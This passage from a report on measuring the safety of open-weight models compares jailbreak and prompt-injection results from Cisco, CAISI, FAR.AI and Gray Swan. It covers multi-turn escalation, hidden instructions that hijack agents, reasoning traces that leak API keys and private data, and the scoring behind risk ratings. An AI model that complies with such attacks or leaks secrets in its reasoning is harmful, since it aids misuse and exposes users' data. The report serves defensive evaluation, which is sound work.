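The lower bound holds only if the successes are real, and judges make mistakes. Another method in the same study had an ASR of 86.8% against GPT-4o according to its own judge. When three judges had to agree, the rate fell to 17.6%. The stricter rule probably discards some real successes, but a buyer can't treat the higher figure as a minimum unless people have checked a sample of the replies.

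### Cisco's test of eight open-weight models

Cisco's *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, November 2025) compares single-turn and multi-turn attacks on eight open-weight models in two separate tests. In the first, each model received 1,024 prompts drawn at random from Cisco's private database, with no follow-up.

The multi-turn test used 96 harmful goals and five strategies, such as escalating gradually from a harmless topic or splitting a request into innocent-looking parts. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, wrote the attacker's messages and also judged the results. Conversations averaged five to ten turns.

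| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | 21.97% | 92.78% | 70.8 |
| Meta Llama 3.3-70B-Instruct | 16.70% | 87.02% | 70.3 |
| Alibaba Qwen3-32B | 12.70% | 86.18% | 73.5 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18.07% | 79.65% | 61.6 |
| Microsoft Phi-4 | 6.35% | 54.20% | 47.9 |
| Zhipu AI GLM-4.5-Air | 7.42% | 48.36% | 40.9 |
| OpenAI GPT-OSS-20b | 6.35% | 39.66% | 33.3 |
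| Google Gemma-3-1B-IT | 15.33% | 25.86% | 10.5 |

Over several turns, Qwen3-32B failed 86.18% of the time, compared with 25.86% for Gemma-3-1B. Their single-turn failure rates were 12.70% and 15.33%, so a buyer who saw only those results would think Qwen3-32B slightly safer.

The single-turn results are close to a tie. With 1,024 prompts for each model, two equally weak models would differ by at least that much about 9% of the time. The multi-turn gap of 60 points is far too large to be due to chance, whether Cisco ran about 62 conversations per model or 499. Cisco gives 499 "across all models", which would be about 62 each, but 96 goals and five strategies make 480 combinations, so 499 may be the number for each model.

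The extra chances an attacker gets in a longer conversation don't explain why the two models changed places. If each turn were an independent attempt that succeeded at the single-turn rate, Qwen3-32B would fail in 49% of five-turn conversations and 74% of ten-turn ones, and Gemma-3-1B would fail in 56% and 81%. Qwen3-32B actually failed more often than this, and Gemma-3-1B failed much less often.

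Cisco says multi-turn attacks succeed two to ten times as often as single-turn ones. The ratios in its table run from 1.7 for Gemma-3-1B to 8.5 for Phi-4. The single-turn and multi-turn tests also used different sets of requests, so the ratios don't isolate the effect of multiple turns.

A later Cisco study, *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), shows this problem more clearly. It reports single-turn and multi-turn tests of 15 closed models, which are available only through their developers' services. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did 55 points worse in the multi-turn test than in the single-turn test, while Amazon's Nova Lite did 35 points better. An attacker who can send several messages can also stop after one, so with the same goals, attacks and judge, extra turns could not make the attacker less successful. The Nova Lite result therefore shows that the two tests differed in more than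 the number of turns.

Using GPT-3.5 Turbo as both attacker and judge could make the measured success rate too low or too high. It was probably weaker than most of its targets, so a better attacker might have succeeded more often, but it may also have counted harmless replies as successes. Cisco warns of both false positives and false negatives, and outsiders can't check the prompts because they are private. Cisco also has a commercial interest in the results because it ran the tests with a product it sells.

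### Why the smallest model held up best

Chang and colleagues think the results reflect the labs' priorities. Google emphasised "rigorous safety protocols" for Gemma, while Meta leaves developers to tailor safety to their own uses of Llama. Mistral acknowledged that its model had no moderation mechanisms. This explanation fits the top and bottom of the multi-turn ranking. It fits the single-turn results less well, because Gemma-3-1B had the fourth-highest failure rate of the eight models.

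Gemma-3-1B's size could also explain the result. It has about one billion parameters, and the next smallest model in the test has 14 billion. A very small model may lose track of a long conversation before the attacker reaches the goal, or its attempt to help may be too poor for the judge to count. A single prompt is easier for a small model to handle, which would explain why Gemma-3-1B did well only in the longer test.

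Weaker models may resist some attacks because they fail to understand them. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that smaller models refused more often than larger ones when harmful requests were written as poems. The researchers suggest that the smaller models could not work out what the poems were asking for, but say this needs further study.

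But small size does not generally protect a model. When Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters, three methods each succeeded on 99% of HarmBench tasks within ten attempts. In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) tested 59 models of up to five billion parameters with 12 kinds of attack, including a multi-turn one. The average ASR was above 40% for 61% of the models. Differences in training explained more of the variation than size did, and Google's Gemma models were among the few that resisted relatively well.

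Google's training therefore probably explains some of the model's resistance, and its limited ability may have helped in the longer conversations. Cisco's results can't separate the two because the test included only one very small model and only one from Google. If larger Gemma 3 models resisted the same conversations equally well, training would be the more likely explanation. Cisco lists comparisons within a model family as future work.

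It matters to a buyer whether a model resists these attacks because it lacks capability, since that resistance would disappear in a more capable version. A model that can't keep track of a ten-message attack may also struggle with a customer conversation of that length.

### CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, used both public and adaptive attacks on GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) calls it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. The testers ran the weights on their own servers without extra filters, as a company hosting the model might. The American closed models in the comparison ran with their usual filters, so any differences in the results may come partly from the filters.

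In CAISI's test of hijacking attacks, each model worked as an agent in a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents. CAISI hid instructions in one of these places to make the agent carry out one of four malicious tasks. For each combination of model, task and hiding place, CAISI used one set of scenarios to choose the best of 31 public attacks, then measured that attack's success rate on another set.

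Selecting an attack on one set of trials and scoring it on another keeps lucky results from inflating its score. Suppose 31 attacks each work 5% of the time, and each gets 20 independent trials. There is a 91% chance that at least one will succeed in at least 15% of its trials. Reporting that attack's original score would exaggerate the danger, while new trials would give 5% on average.

None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2 in the final test.

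CAISI then used its own red-teaming software to search for hijacking attacks tailored to each model. Each iteration tested one new candidate, and the testers recorded the success rate of the best attack so far. They repeated the search five times and reported the median and the spread, because a single search might find a strong attack by chance.

GLM-5.2 withstood more iterations than the other open-weight models but fewer than the American closed ones. The 0% from the public attacks therefore doesn't show that it is immune. The automated search covered only one malicious task and one hiding place, so the ranking might differ for other combinations.

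For its cyber misuse test, CAISI wrote 30 requests with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, such as help with sabotage. It tried them first without a jailbreak, then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on each model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both times. CAISI doesn't mention using separate data to choose the jailbreaks. If it chose them using the same 30 requests, the jailbreaks' measured success rate would tend to be too high, which would make GLM-5.2's low rate more reassuring.

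GLM-5.2 refused none of ten tasks that required building working attacks on V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Each task supplied a version of V8 with a known flaw and gave the model up to 300 turns. Ten tasks is a small sample, and a model that refused 31% of such tasks would still have a 2.5% chance of refusing none of the ten.

The tasks had no stated malicious purpose, and legitimate security researchers do the same kind of work, so some developers might not want a model to refuse such tasks. But a criminal can leave out the purpose. CAISI concludes that the safeguards don't fully prevent help with offensive work unless the request is openly malicious. A jailbreak test can't detect this weakness, because the attacker doesn't need a jailbreak.

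In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart found that the safeguards of Kimi K3, a newer model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did not stop it from attempting exploit development, as was the case with GLM-5.2. In one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 also completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that had no active defenders (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

GLM-5.2 was also more willing than the American models to answer sensitive biology questions, and it gave more detail. The testers did not measure whether the answers were accurate. They describe all their misuse results as a lower bound, because anyone with the weights can remove the refusals by other means.

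### Why a jailbreak can make answers less useful

In the cyber test, the best jailbreak tended to reduce the detail in GLM-5.2's replies, which CAISI measured by counting the keywords that a relevant answer should contain. Jailbreaks often had the same effect in biology.

A likely reason is that a jailbreak gives the model an extra job. It may have to decode a cipher or maintain a role while working on the request itself. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) gives a name to the loss, which researchers can measure with questions that have known answers:

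jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) / normal accuracy

If a model normally answers 80% of questions correctly but only 60% under a jailbreak, the tax is 25%.

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this tax for 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's Claude models, using five sets of science questions. The average was 33.1% for Haiku 4.5, the least capable model, and 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting. Nineteen of the jailbreaks used ciphers, which the weaker models often failed to decode. Longer jailbreaks generally reduced accuracy more, and accuracy fell more on questions that needed several steps of reasoning than on questions of fact.

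Researchers at Anthropic advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks ruining a model's answers, even though the company would benefit if jailbreaks had that effect. One automated attack reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2%.

GLM-5.2's results may also have a simpler explanation. It refused most of the cyber requests, so the average detail depends largely on what its refusals contained. A model that declines a plain request may still discuss the subject and use some of the expected keywords, but it may give a much shorter refusal if it recognises a jailbreak. CAISI does not establish which explanation is right.

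### How much time and access an attacker needs

FAR.AI's 2026 test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a very different result. The model refused every direct request about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and other terrorism-related activities. But *Security Stress Test* describes three attacks that almost always worked and barely reduced the model's ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

| Success rate | Attacker's time | What the attacker had to control |
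|---|---|---|
| 100% | About 15 minutes | The user's message |
| 99.6% | About 45 minutes | The user's message and the operator's instructions |
| 99.6% | About 150 minutes | Both of these and the start of the model's reply |

The quickest attack was also the most successful, because it reused the public jailbreak written for an earlier DeepSeek model. The 15 minutes therefore do not include the work of inventing that jailbreak. The same text worked for many requests, so each further request took almost no effort.

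A company that offers DeepSeek-V4-Pro as a chatbot can keep control of the operator's instructions and the start of each reply. That would prevent the second and third attacks as FAR.AI carried them out, but not the first. Anyone who runs the model privately can use all three attacks. FAR.AI doesn't give the number of prompts or describe its judge, so a buyer can't calculate how precise the 99.6% is.

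### Plotting success against effort

A single ASR does not measure how much effort an attack took. Ehghaghi and colleagues compare a model that complies immediately with one that refuses nine times and complies on the tenth attempt. If the tester allows ten attempts, both have an ASR of 100%.

They recommend plotting success at every budget up to the limit:

R(n) = goals achieved within n attempts / all goals

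The horizontal axis can show the number of attempts or the attacker's time, money or computing work. Ehghaghi and colleagues chose computing work and summarised each curve by the amount an attack needed to achieve half its goals. They used this measure to compare three sizes of Qwen2.5. One attack disguised each request with ready-made templates, and another, GCG, used the model's weights to calculate a string to add to the prompt.

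| Parameters | Templates: ASR in 10 attempts | Templates: operations to reach 50% | GCG: ASR in 10 attempts | GCG: operations to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 99% | 8.2 trillion | 99% | 20.0 trillion |
| 3 billion | 98% | 13.4 trillion | 81% | 173.7 trillion |
| 7 billion | 94% | 22.8 trillion | 73% | 399.7 trillion |

The template attack succeeded almost equally often on all three models, but it needed nearly three times as much computing on the largest as on the smallest. For GCG, the difference was twentyfold. However, the largest model has about 14 times as many parameters as the smallest, and the computing needed for each GCG step rises roughly in proportion. Most of the twentyfold difference therefore comes from running a bigger model, and the difference would be much smaller on a curve plotted against attempts.

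The curve also shows whether the tester stopped too soon. In *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), doubling the budget from 10 to 20 attempts made little difference for Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 70B because attack success had already nearly levelled off. For OpenAI's gpt-oss models, most of the increase in attack success came between 10 and 50 attempts. A test that stopped at 10 would have made the gpt-oss models look much safer than they were against an attacker who kept trying.

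When measuring a full curve would take too many attempts, a tester can estimate how many an attacker would need to reach a chosen ASR, such as 90%. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) proposes predicting this number from a smaller test. The report should label the prediction as an estimate, because it could be wrong if the attack behaves differently over more attempts than the test covered.

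A useful report would also include:

- *The attacker.* The reader needs to know which model or people wrote the attacks and what access they had.
- *The full budget.* Turns, retries and fresh starts all give the attacker more chances, so "ten attempts" isn't specific enough.
- *The variation between runs.* Repeating the search, as CAISI did, shows how much one result depended on luck.
- *Separate costs for finding and using an attack.* *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for testing models, records the two separately. A jailbreak that takes a day to find but works on every request is more dangerous than one that takes an hour of searching each time.

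### What human red-teamers add

People can invent attacks that the designers of attack software didn't anticipate. Panfilov and colleagues note that people came up with some successful strategies that automated searches had not found. Someone who finds a trick for one request can also try it on others. But software that uses a model's weights can find effective strings of text that no person would think to write.

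The best evidence on human attackers comes from a three-week public competition with a $40,000 prize pool, run by the AI security company Gray Swan. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 models, some of them open-weight. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and its final reply didn't reveal it. The attempts succeeded 8,648 times, at least once against every model.

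The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes rose almost linearly with the number of attempts, so there was no sign that participants were running out of ideas. A few skilled people accounted for a large share of the successes, so a company hiring two or three red-teamers could get very different results depending on whom it chose.

The conditions favoured the attackers. Participants could read the agent's conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action they had to cause, whereas a real attacker would usually have to guess. These advantages are a good reason not to read 8.5% as the chance that a stranger's email will take over a company's agent. They also lead Dziemian and colleagues to call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single planted message, but that claim is too strong because more skilled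 participants might have done better with the same information.

The competition also produced attacks that testers can reuse. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks on the more robust models often worked on the weaker ones, but not the other way round. A tester with a small budget should therefore start with attacks that worked on a robust model. These are harder to obtain, because the 95 attacks that Gray Swan published worked on Alibaba's Qwen model but on none of the closed models.

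These attacks will become outdated, as other known attacks do. However, Gray Swan has repeated the competition with newer models, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

Panfilov and colleagues predict that human red-teamers will become less effective as models overtake them in general ability. They estimate a person's skill at manipulating models from a multiple-choice test score, which is a rough proxy at best. If they are right, a low success rate for human attackers will become weaker evidence of safety, because criminals will be able to use more capable models to write their attacks.

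## How visible reasoning changes the tests

A reasoning model's trace and answer can differ. For example, the model may describe a harmful method in the trace and then refuse in the answer. Testers therefore have to decide which text to grade. They also have to decide how long to let the model reason. The grading rule alone can change the measured failure rate by more than 20 percentage points.

### Finding where the trace ends

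Models mark the end of the trace with tags, which differ between model families. vLLM, a program for running open-weight models, returns the trace and the answer in separate fields, as its *Reasoning Outputs* explains, but it needs the right settings for each family. According to NVIDIA's *Reasoning Parsing*, some models start reasoning without an opening tag, and others may keep reasoning after the user switches it off.

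A scanner can easily mishandle a reasoning trace. garak removes the trace before grading only if the tester has specified both a start marker and an end marker, so a trace with no opening tag might stay in the graded text. Its default limit of 150 tokens per reply is even less suitable for reasoning models than HarmBench's 512. NVIDIA's *Evaluation of Reasoning Models* notes that such limits cover the trace and the answer together, and advises testers to check that the reasoning finished.

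Suppose 20 of a model's 100 replies hit the limit before the answer begins, and 8 of the other 80 contain a harmful answer. The ASR is 10% if the tester leaves out the unfinished replies, 8% if the tester counts them as safe, and 28% if the tester counts them as harmful.

Otroshi Shahreza (2026), in *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, left out replies that hit the limit of 8,192 tokens. This excluded at most 9% of replies from the released models. But an early training version of Apertus 8B, a Swiss open-weight model, hit the limit in 47% of replies, mostly because it got stuck repeating itself. A rate based on the remaining 53% may not be typical of the model.

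### One set of replies, four failure rates

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeChain*, sent harmful requests to DeepSeek-R1 and six smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on its outputs. They graded each trace and each answer separately. For every 1,000 replies to requests from a set called StrongREJECT, the results were:

| | Safe answer | Unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Safe trace | 411 | 17 |
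| Unsafe trace | 224 | 348 |

A tester who grades only the answers counts 17 + 348 = 365 failures, or 36.5%. A tester who also counts unsafe traces adds the 224 replies with an unsafe trace and a safe answer, which raises the rate to 58.9%. The second column below gives the same calculation for WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts.

| What counts as a failure | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak |
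|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answer | 36.5% | 43.0% |
| Unsafe trace | 57.2% | 44.6% |
| Either unsafe | 58.9% | 51.1% |
| Both unsafe | 34.8% | 36.5% |

The right scoring rule depends on who can read the trace. If a company's chatbot never displays it, the answer-only failure rate is the best guide to how much harmful text customers will see. Someone who runs the model privately can read everything, so a tester assessing misuse should count a failure in either the trace or the answer. Many studies grade only the answer, as *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) does when it labels replies as refusals or compliance. Their rates can't be compared directly with rates that include the trace.

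### Early results for R1 and later ones

The best-known early comparison is from February 2025. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, had GPT-4o grade DeepSeek-R1's traces and answers with the same instructions. The traces were less safe in all four tests:

| Test | Safe answers | Safe traces |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that break laws or company policies | 51.6% | 48.5% |
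| Requests for help with cyberattacks | 7.4% | 4.8% |
| Misuse of a tool that runs code | 49.6% | 38.9% |
| Jailbreak prompts | 33.2% | 18.9% |

The jailbreak figures warrant some caution because the paper also reports an attack success rate of 73.9% for R1 on that set, which would leave only 26.1% of answers safe.

Some of the unsafe traces were worse than others. When asked how to break into the United Nations' networks, the model listed techniques in its trace before it refused. Another trace, about evading plagiarism checkers, identified the problem early and considered legitimate advice to give instead, but included some related information. Labelling a whole trace "safe" or "unsafe" hides this difference, so *HarmThoughts* (2026) labels each sentence by whether it moves towards or away from compliance.

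Newer models don't always show such a gap. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 5,000 replies from two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, and from copies of them with their refusals removed. Overall, 46% of the traces and 45% of the answers were unsafe. The altered copies probably narrowed the gap, since a model that can't refuse is likely to write harmful text in both its trace and its answer.

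Traces are also harder to grade. Wu and colleagues tested 18 models designed to detect unsafe text and gave each an F1 score, which is high only if a detector catches most unsafe text and raises few false alarms. The best detector for traces scored 84% on traces and 86% on answers, while WildGuard scored 60% and 70%. Most of the correct labels came from a majority vote of three other language models, so the scores partly measure agreement with those models.

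This weakens the comparison by Jiang and colleagues, who used Llama Guard as their judge. Llama Guard matched human grades on 88% of 272 replies, more than the three other methods they tested, including a search for refusal phrases, which matched on 70%. But in tests by Wu and colleagues, five versions of Llama Guard scored between 24% and 64% on traces. Many of the 224 replies graded as having unsafe traces and safe answers may therefore be misgraded.

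### Reasoning length as a test setting

Jiang and colleagues also changed how long the distilled models reasoned. They inserted an empty trace, inserted a short one saying that the request needed little thought, or kept the model reasoning by removing the tag that ends the trace. These are the shares of safe replies to the StrongREJECT requests for two of the models:

| Reasoning | 7 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
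|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| One short sentence | 94.2% | 99.7% |
| Normal | 36.4% | 55.3% |
| Extended | 42.2% | 86.9% |

Replies were safer when the models reasoned either less or more than normal. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a model with no trace responds safely by default, while a very long trace gives it more opportunity to detect a problem. The grading explains part of the improvement without reasoning, because the judge read the trace and answer together and an empty trace contains nothing to flag. It can't explain all of it, because 36.5% of the answers were unsafe on their own with normal reasoning, while without reasoning fewer than 5% of replies were unsafe in every distilled model.

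A company could switch reasoning off for safety, but it would lose the ability it probably chose the model for. Test results for one mode also don't apply to the other.

Later studies found no general rule linking the amount of reasoning to jailbreak success. *Strong but Brittle* (2025) tested OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and two of its attacks succeeded more than 85% of the time at every level. In *D-REX* (2025), models that wrote longer traces had higher jailbreak rates, but within any one model, trace length didn't consistently predict whether a jailbreak would succeed. Other differences between the models, such as their safety training, may explain the higher rates.

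The content of a model's reasoning may matter more than its length. *RAPO* (2026) measured how much of each reasoning trace dealt with safety. On one set of disguised harmful requests, the share averaged 27.9% when the model refused and 15.7% when the jailbreak worked. More reasoning could therefore make little difference unless the model uses it to consider the risks of the request rather than how to carry it out.

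A tester should report the number of reasoning tokens as well as the effort setting, because the same setting can mean different things in different models. According to the documentation for Inspect, a testing tool from UK AISI, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models treat the setting as a maximum and may not reason at all about an easy prompt.

Long reasoning can itself be a weakness. HiddenLayer found that asking R1 for a program to decode Base64 often sent it into a loop that ended only when the system timed out. Martin and colleagues warn that attackers could use such prompts to slow down a service or run up its costs. A test with a low token limit would cut the loop short and miss the problem.

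### Secrets that appear in the trace

A trace can reveal information that is missing from the answer. In Trend Micro's post *DeepSeek-R1*, the system prompt contained an API key (a password that lets one program use another) and an instruction not to reveal it. The user asked a question that required R1 to write a web request, and R1 included the key when it worked out the request in its trace. The user had not asked for the key, and the answer left it out.

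Trend Micro also ran garak against the full R1. Attacks that sought sensitive data or insecure output succeeded more often than those aimed at toxic language or jailbreaks. The company suspected that the visible trace was responsible but said this needed more research. Martin and colleagues also warned that the trace could expose prompts and internal logic.

The trace can also help an attacker choose the next prompt. When R1 refused to impersonate someone, Trend Micro's testers asked about its rules and found an exception in the trace for requests that were clearly hypothetical. They then wrote a prompt that used the exception, and it worked.

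Other models have the same weakness. When its developers gave K2-V2, another open-weight reasoning model, a password to protect, it sometimes wrote the password in its trace while checking a user's guess. *K2-V2* (2025) reports similar problems in several proprietary models.

Telling a model to keep private data out of its reasoning trace rarely works. In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) gave models invented personal profiles and told them to replace private details with placeholders while reasoning. R1 used a placeholder in only 5% of its traces and included private data in 49%. Most of the leaks the researchers examined by hand were simple recall. For instance, when asked whether to share someone's age, a model would begin by stating it.

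Green and colleagues also made three models reason for longer, from 175 to 1,050 tokens. The share of answers that kept private data private rose by about 10 percentage points on average, but the share of reasoning traces that did so fell by 12 points. A scanner that checked only the answers would report that longer reasoning had improved privacy.

The November 2026 study by Otroshi Shahreza found similar results in newer models. Each system prompt contained invented records for three people and a rule that each person could see only their own. One of the three then asked for another's data, for example by giving a wrong social security number and asking the model to correct it. Depending on the model, between 3% and 49% of finished replies leaked protected data in the trace but not in the answer.

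| Model | Leaks in the answer | Leaks in the answer or trace |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 79% | 87% |
| Qwen3 8B | 42% | 65% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think | 0% | 50% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 3% |

Olmo's and Gemma's answers look equally safe, but Olmo's traces make it unsuitable for any application that displays them. With reasoning switched off, Qwen3 8B leaked data in 55% of its answers and Apertus 8B in 69%. Reasoning therefore reduced leakage in Qwen3's answers and increased it in Apertus's, while total leakage rose for both. Most of these figures come from a fixed search for the protected data. Two language-model judges agreed with that search on about 95% of answers but only 85% and 74% of traces, partly because the judges counted details the user had already mentioned.

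### What hiding the trace can do

Trend Micro advises companies to filter the reasoning trace out of a chatbot's replies. Filtering is easy when the serving software separates the trace from the answer, and it stops most accidental leaks to users. Companies should also check their logs, where the full trace may remain.

A filter that relies on tags will miss reasoning that appears outside them. Green and colleagues found signs of such reasoning in 6% of R1's answers. In one, the model refused to give a user's age, started reasoning again and then stated it. They also prompted models to repeat their own reasoning, which in about a quarter of cases revealed at least one private detail that a similar attack on the system prompt did not.

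A hidden trace can also leak later in the conversation if the application feeds it back to the model. In Otroshi Shahreza's study, Olmo 3 7B Think repeated part of a record from its earlier trace in 8 of 57 conversations, even though the application had removed the record from the system prompt. Most of the other models almost never did this.

Even a refusal can reveal private information. When asked whether a person had a mental-health diagnosis, Qwen3 32B with reasoning on refused in 75% of cases where the person had one and 25% of cases where they did not. If half the people on file had such a diagnosis, a refusal would raise the chance that a particular person had one from 50% to 75%. Hiding the reasoning trace would not prevent this, because the refusal is in the answer.

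When Green and colleagues removed private details from the trace before the models wrote their answers, privacy improved by about 3 percentage points on average, but the models shared appropriate information 8 points less often. It is safer to keep secrets out of the prompt, for instance by having the application load only the logged-in user's record.

None of these measures prevents misuse by someone who runs the weights privately. That person sees every token and can read a harmful method in the trace even if the answer is a refusal. Leakage is less of a concern in this case, because people who write their own system prompts already know what they contain.

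### Full R1 and its distilled versions

The six smaller R1 models, known as distilled versions, began as existing Qwen and Llama models, which DeepSeek trained further on R1's outputs. Jiang and colleagues measured the following shares of safe replies:

| Model | Starting point | Harmful requests | Jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.2% | 48.8% |
| R1 7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.4% | 49.6% |
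| R1 8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 48.8% |
| R1 14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 42.8% | 54.8% |
| R1 32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 50.5% | 57.2% |
| R1 70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 55.3% | 67.2% |
| Full R1 (671B) | DeepSeek-V3-Base | 84.7% | 62.8% |

The full model was much safer on plain harmful requests but about level with the 70B version on jailbreaks, where the difference of 4.4 points on 250 prompts could easily be due to chance. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, the 70B version gave safe answers to 22.3% of the cyberattack requests, and the full R1 to 7.4%. A buyer therefore can't assume that the full model is always safer, or adjust one version's score by a fixed amount to get another's.

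One reason is that the versions had different safety training. DeepSeek rewarded the full R1 for harmless output in a late stage of training. The distilled versions inherited their base models' safety training, which learning from R1's outputs could weaken. Zhou and colleagues compared the distilled 70B version with the Llama model it came from. The distilled model gave a smaller share of safe answers in all four tests of harmful requests. In the test about running code, the share was 43.2%, compared with 70.4% for the original Llama. On jailbreak prompts, however, the distilled model had the lower attack success rate, at 74.6% compared with 82.1%.

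The distilled versions also have their own files and weights, so a clean scan of the full R1 doesn't cover them. Because AppSOC didn't specify which version it tested, a buyer can't know which of these results to compare with the 8.3 score. A useful report would give the full repository name and exact file version.

### Whether a trace explains the answer

When a jailbreak works, the trace often appears to show why. For example, the model may recognise the danger and then decide the request is acceptable because it is for a story. Zhou and colleagues found that R1's trace usually determined whether the answer was safe. If the model considered safety and decided against the request, it refused, and otherwise it normally complied. In the StrongREJECT results above, 61% of answers were unsafe after an unsafe trace, compared with 4% after a safe one.

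These figures make the trace a good predictor of the answer, but they don't establish that the stated reason caused it. A persuasive jailbreak might produce both a permissive trace and a harmful answer. Stronger evidence comes from changing the trace and seeing whether the answer changes. Two such experiments show that the text of a trace can affect the answer. The answers became much safer when Jiang and colleagues emptied the trace, and Martin and colleagues got R1 to write that the sky isn't blue by inserting false reasoning.

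A statement in a reasoning trace doesn't necessarily affect the model's answer. When Green and colleagues replaced the private details in R1's traces with placeholders, its answers were no more private, scoring 0.95 both times. A further experiment indicated that R1 was taking the details from the prompt and not from its trace. The same change did make some other models' answers more private, so the R1 result can't be generalised.

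R1's training gives little reason to expect its traces to explain its answers faithfully. The rewards for the preliminary R1-Zero did not depend on whether the trace accurately described how the model reached its answer. A later stage rewarded harmless traces, which could have taught R1 to write reassuring ones.

A tester can still use the trace to form a guess and test it. If the fictional setting appears in the trace as the reason for complying, the tester can resend the request several times without the story and compare the results. Trend Micro did something similar when it found the exception for hypothetical requests in R1's trace and wrote a prompt to exploit it. That prompt's success is better evidence that the exception mattered than the appearance of the rule in the trace.

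## How test results become a single risk score

Scanning a model's files, trying thousands of prompts and grading both the traces and the answers can produce many pages of results. Vendors combine these into a single number, usually by averaging with weights or multiplying, so that buyers can compare models quickly. Somebody has to choose what goes into the number and how much each part counts, and those choices can move it by several points even when the model hasn't changed.

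### The tests behind the 8.3

The rating of 8.3 out of 10 for DeepSeek-R1 began with about 6,400 tests, according to Dark Reading. AppSOC published six failure rates:

| Category | Failure rate | What went wrong, in AppSOC's account |
|---|---|---|
| Malware generation | 93% | The model wrote malicious scripts or code |
| Jailbreaking | 91% | It produced harmful or restricted content |
| Prompt injection | 86% | Hostile prompts led to incorrect output, policy violations or "system compromise" |
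| Hallucinations | 81% | It stated false or invented facts |
| Supply chain | 72% | The origins of its training data and its external dependencies were unclear |
| Toxicity | 68% | It used toxic or harmful language |

Five of these figures can easily be read as shares of test prompts, but the supply chain figure can't. Whether DeepSeek documented where its training data came from is a yes-or-no question, so repeated attacks couldn't produce a figure of 72%. Dark Reading described the category differently, as unsafe recommendations of software packages, such as the invented "mlj" package that Trend Micro got from R1, which a tester could count. The difference matters to a buyer, who can check package names automatically but can't supply missing documentation about training data.

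The numbers in the two accounts also differ. Dark Reading reported a failure rate of 98.8% for malware, not 93%, and a separate rate of 86.7% for viruses. It listed nine categories and put the median failure rate at around 46%. If those nine had included the six rates in the table, the median would have been at least 81%. The figures must therefore come from different groupings of the tests or different runs, but which of these is unclear from either account. AppSOC's six rates also leave out the one result its co-founder considered passable, a 1.4% failure rate for leaks of training data.

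All of this applies to an unspecified version of DeepSeek-R1. AppSOC thought other versions probably had the same weaknesses, but Jiang and colleagues found that the full model and its distilled versions can behave very differently.

### Four components, one of them clearly from tests

AppSOC did not average the six failure rates. It calculated four component scores, on which a higher number means more risk, and combined those:

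| Component | Score | What goes into it |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 9.8 | Problems found in testing, compared with the customer's security policy if there is one |
| Compliance | 9.0 | The publisher's location, the licence and information about the training data |
| Operational | 6.7 | Network exposure and the model's provenance |
| Adoption | 3.4 | Downloads, likes and security issues reported by users |

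The security score can't be a plain or weighted average of the six published rates, because the highest is 93% and no average could exceed 9.3. The formula might give extra weight to severe failures or include results that AppSOC didn't publish. It's also unclear whether clean files, such as those Protect AI and HiddenLayer found in R1, would have lowered the score.

AppSOC attributed R1's compliance score to a publisher based in China and to datasets of unknown origin, so the score would presumably have been just as high if R1 had refused every attack. Both facts can matter a great deal to a company with legal obligations, but how they matter varies by country and industry. The operational score includes network exposure, which depends on where the buyer installs the model. AppSOC used industry averages for such factors, so the result describes a typical customer and may not fit any actual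 one.

Adoption is the strangest of the four. Downloads and likes measure popularity, and in early 2025 DeepSeek-R1 was popular partly because it was in the news. AppSOC wrote that 325 vulnerabilities noted by users "played a key role in this relatively low score". That seems backwards, since reported vulnerabilities should raise a risk score. A popular model also has more people looking for problems, so a count of reports is of little use unless the vendor adjusts it for the number of users.

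The components also overlap. Poor documentation of the training data counts toward both the supply chain failure rate and the compliance component, and may also affect the provenance part of the operational score. One gap in DeepSeek's documentation could therefore raise the total through three components.

### Weights that would produce 8.3

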